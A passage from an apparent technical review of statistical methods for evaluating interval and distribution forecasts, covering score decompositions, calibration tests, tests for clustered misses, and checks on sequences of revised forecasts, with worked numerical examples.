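Nested intervals are a problem for this method because they can't be ordered. For example, 10 to 20 starts lower than 12 to 18, but 12 to 18 ends lower. If most pairs are nested, the regression can pool only a few cases and fits individual outcomes too closely. This would happen with daily stock returns, where the centre of the forecast hardly moves and only the width changes. Allen and colleagues recommend at least 500 cases, most of them comparable. The same decomposition exists for full distributions, but two distributions must meet a stricter condition than two intervals to be ordered.

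### What the simulations and data sets show

Allen and colleagues extended the weather example to six forecasters and drew 1,000 outcomes. The table gives five of them.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average length | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, centred on μ | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Unfocused | 89% | 3.68 | 4.56 |
| Climatological | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Biased up or down by 1 at random | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
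| Wrong sign, centred on −μ | 56% | 3.29 | 14.55 |

The unfocused forecaster averages the ideal distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. Its PIT is uniform and its coverage is correct, just like the ideal forecaster's, but it is neither auto-calibrated nor isotonically calibrated. In the score decomposition, it has more miscalibration and less discrimination than the ideal forecaster.

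The forecaster with the wrong sign knows μ exactly, so reversing the sign would make its forecasts ideal. An order-preserving recalibration can't do this, and at best replaces every interval with the same constant one. The decomposition therefore gives zero discrimination and counts the whole excess in score over the constant interval, about 8.6 points, as miscalibration. Allen and colleagues reasonably consider such forecasts unlikely in practice.

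They then compared eight methods on three data sets: school test results from Tennessee (433 test cases), bicycle rentals in Washington (2,178) and comments on Facebook posts (8,190). Overall coverage was between 87% and 91% in every case. On the school data, miscalibration exceeded discrimination for most methods, so a constant interval would have scored better. Scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.28, and simple ridge regression did better than most of the neural networks. On the bicycle data, the two networks trained to predict quantiles scored 0.79 and 0.93, while the two ridge methods scored about 3.

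The Facebook data show why comparing average lengths at equal coverage, a common practice in conformal prediction, isn't enough.

| Method, Facebook data | Coverage | Average length | Interval score | Comparable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 90% | 3.72 | 12.59 | 100% |
| Random forest, scaled by local spread | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 | 97% |
| Quantile network with conformal step | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 | 60% |
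| Quantile network alone | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 | 59% |

The conformal step made the quantile network's intervals 29% shorter with about the same coverage, but it worsened their interval score. The scores imply that outcomes outside the intervals missed them by an average of about 2.5 units with the conformal step and 1.3 without it. The random forest's average miss was about 3.0 units. Allen and colleagues found that the forest had high discrimination but also high miscalibration.

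The split between discrimination and miscalibration is less reliable for these data for two reasons. About 40% of the pairs were nested for both quantile networks. Many posts also got no comments, so the lower end of the interval was often zero, and a one-sided interval would have suited the data better.

Estimated miscalibration also has a noise floor. The regression is fitted to the same outcomes that it scores, so the estimate can't be negative, and chance makes it positive even for perfect forecasts. In a simulation by Allen and colleagues, it was above zero for the ideal forecaster. They also found it above zero for every method on every data set, but this doesn't show that none was isotonically calibrated, as they conclude.

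### Do two forecasters differ by more than chance?

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) provides a test for whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or in discrimination. The test applies to predicted means and quantiles, so someone with interval forecasts would test each end separately. Dimitriadis and Puke recalibrate forecasts with a straight line, fitted by regressing the outcomes on the forecasts. Calibrated forecasts have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. They don't use isotonic regression because it tends to overfit and its large-sample behaviour is unclear for time series.

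The main example uses forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns, which banks call value-at-risk, for S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022. The first model uses intraday prices, the second (GARCH) uses daily returns, and the third takes the 1% quantile of returns over the past 250 days. The p-values are for the hypothesis that the line has intercept 0 and slope 1.

| Model | p-value | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
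|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices within the day | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| Past 250 days | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

The calibration test rejects the two best models and accepts the worst. Banking rules rely on such tests, so they can favour a model that reacts slowly to a crisis. Comparing scores alone would favour the first model but would not show that recalibration would improve it the most.

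The new test checks whether a difference such as 0.270 against 0.077 is larger than sampling error would produce. It needs special treatment when a true value is zero, because an estimate that can't be negative doesn't vary symmetrically around zero. This makes the test somewhat conservative, but it can still detect differences that a comparison of total scores misses. For US inflation, professional forecasters and consumers were similarly calibrated and their total scores usually didn't differ significantly, but the professionals had significantly better discrimination.

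A straight line can miss curved errors, such as forecasts that are too high at both ends of the scale and too low in the middle. Dimitriadis and Puke found no sign of such errors in their applications. The regression can also include variables other than the forecast. Adding μ in the weather example would raise the climatological forecaster's miscalibration from 0 to 1.71, because the recalibrated intervals could then use information that the forecaster ignored.

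### Misses that cluster in time

Forecasts made in sequence can have the right overall coverage but miss many times in a row, for example when a model is slow to adjust to a more volatile market. *Evaluating interval forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) objected that most studies tested only overall coverage, even when the size of the errors clearly changed over time.

*Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) sets out the three hypotheses in Christoffersen's framework: that misses occur at the stated rate, that they are independent of one another, and that both are true. The test of independence compares the chance of a miss after a miss with the chance of a miss after a hit.

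Suppose a forecaster issues 90% intervals for 40 days. The first ten intervals contain the outcome, the next four miss it and the last 26 contain it, so coverage is exactly 90%. The table counts the 39 pairs of successive days.

| | Next day a hit | Next day a miss |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 34 | 1 |
| After a miss | 1 | 3 |

The miss rate is 1/35, or 3%, after a hit and 3/4 after a miss. A model with a single miss rate of 4/39 gives this sequence a log-likelihood of

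35 ln(35/39) + 4 ln(4/39) = −12.90.

Allowing two different rates gives

34 ln(34/35) + ln(1/35) + 3 ln(3/4) + ln(1/4) = −6.79.

The test statistic is twice the difference, 12.2. The 5% threshold is 3.84, so the test rejects independence.

That threshold is a large-sample approximation, so it may be inaccurate with only four misses. Wallis (2001) recast the tests as contingency tables like the one above and examined their exact distributions in small samples. If four misses fall at random among 40 days, the exact probability that they are all consecutive is 37/91,390, or about 0.04%.

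The test uses a lag of only one day, so it can miss other patterns. In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) showed that the test is unsuitable when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day. They considered a regression-based test and a modified version of Christoffersen's test instead.

Dumitrescu and colleagues divide the sequence into blocks and check whether the number of misses per block has a binomial distribution. In the example, four blocks of ten days have 0, 4, 0 and 0 misses. The average squared distance from the expected count of 1 is 3, compared with 0.9 for independent misses. Counting by block can detect dependence over several days, but four blocks are too few for a reliable test. (The e-values described earlier are an alternative for someone who wants to check the results every day.)

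Clustered misses are a sign of failure only if the forecaster knew each outcome before making the next forecast. If a bank forecasts inflation a year ahead every quarter, one oil shock can cause four misses in a row before the bank learns of the first.

### Information the forecaster didn't use

*Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner* (Tsyplakov, 2015) gives a general way to test whether a forecaster made full use of any information known at the time, not only past misses. The examiner may know less than the forecaster, as when an outsider evaluates a central bank's forecasts. The forecast itself is then a source of information, so Tsyplakov requires outcomes to follow the forecast distribution among cases where the forecast and everything the examiner knows are the same. Forecasts that are calibrated given all the forecaster's information meet this requirement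 if that information includes everything the examiner knows.

A simple test multiplies PIT − 0.5 by a variable w that was known when the forecast was made. If the forecasts are calibrated, the product averages zero. Suppose there are 100 monthly inflation forecasts, and w is 1 if oil prices had just risen and −1 if they had just fallen, with 50 cases of each. The mean PIT is 0.58 after rises and 0.42 after falls, so it is 0.50 overall and the forecasts look unbiased. But the product averages 0.08. Its standard error is √(1/12)/√100 = 0.029 if the cases are independent, which gives a t-ratio of 2.8. On average, the forecasts were too low after oil prices rose and too high after they fell.

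This test detects bias. To check the spread, one converts each PIT to the matching point v of a standard normal distribution (a PIT of 0.975 becomes 1.96) and tests whether (v² − 1)w averages zero. For normal forecasts, v is the z-score, so this test extends the earlier test of adaptivity to any continuous distribution.

Tsyplakov proves that tests based only on the PIT and outside variables can miss failures when the forecaster knew more than the examiner. For example, the three seasonal forecasts have a uniform PIT overall, and an examiner who knows nothing else has no outside variable to test. Weighting by a feature of the forecast, such as whether it gave "normal" a 50% chance, reveals the failure. So it makes sense to include the forecast's mean or width among the variables, and rival forecasts if they were available at the time.

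The variables must be ones the forecaster could have known, so a test should use economic statistics as published before the forecast, since they are often revised later. The standard error must also allow for overlap between forecast periods. Tsyplakov gives the example of 64 one-year-ahead forecasts of Swedish inflation, issued about once a quarter. Successive forecast periods overlap by about nine months, so if the errors build up evenly over the year, the 64 forecasts carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

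### Repeated forecasts of one event

Sometimes a forecaster keeps updating a forecast of the same outcome, such as next year's economic growth or an election result. If someone gives a candidate a 60% chance and expects to say 70% next week, they should say 70% now. In general, a calibrated forecast equals the average of the forecasts that might replace it.

For forecasts that are single numbers, an established check is whether the revisions average zero and are uncorrelated. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, developed the first test for sequences of full distributions:

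1. Draw a random value from the second forecast and compute its PIT under the first forecast.
2. Do the same for each later pair, drawing from the newer forecast and using the older one for the PIT.
3. For the last forecast, compute the PIT of the actual outcome.
4. Test whether all these values are uniform and independent.

The random draws stand in for outcomes, so Wilkinson and Ferro call the results synthetic PIT values. In one of their examples, a forecaster moves only halfway from the previous forecast to the current best estimate. If the first forecast is 0 and news raises the best estimate to 1, the forecaster says 0.5, then 0.75 if no more news arrives. The second revision is predictable, so the next synthetic PIT value depends on the earlier forecasts.

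In another example, the outcome is the sum of independent steps that become known one at a time. The forecaster believes that each step has a standard deviation of 2, but it is really 1. The forecast means are right at every stage, so checking their revisions doesn't reveal the error. The synthetic PIT values cluster around 0.5, because successive forecasts differ less than their widths imply. This clustering is weak at first. On the normal scale, the values should have a variance of 1, but their variance is 0.925 for the first of ten forecasts, 0.625 for the ninth and 0.25 for the last. Detecting the problem would therefore usually take many sequences.

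The test can also miss inconsistencies between forecasts that aren't adjacent. Wilkinson and Ferro construct three forecasts in which both adjacent pairs pass but the first and third are inconsistent. Repeating the test without the middle forecast reveals the inconsistency.

A more serious limitation is that the test uses the actual outcome only at the last step. If a forecaster updates 20 times, 19 of the 20 values come from comparing forecasts with one another. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that a calibrated sequence for one outcome would probably still pass if paired with an unrelated outcome. The test mainly checks whether the forecaster updates coherently, so a checker also needs to compare the forecasts made at each stage with the outcomes of many events.
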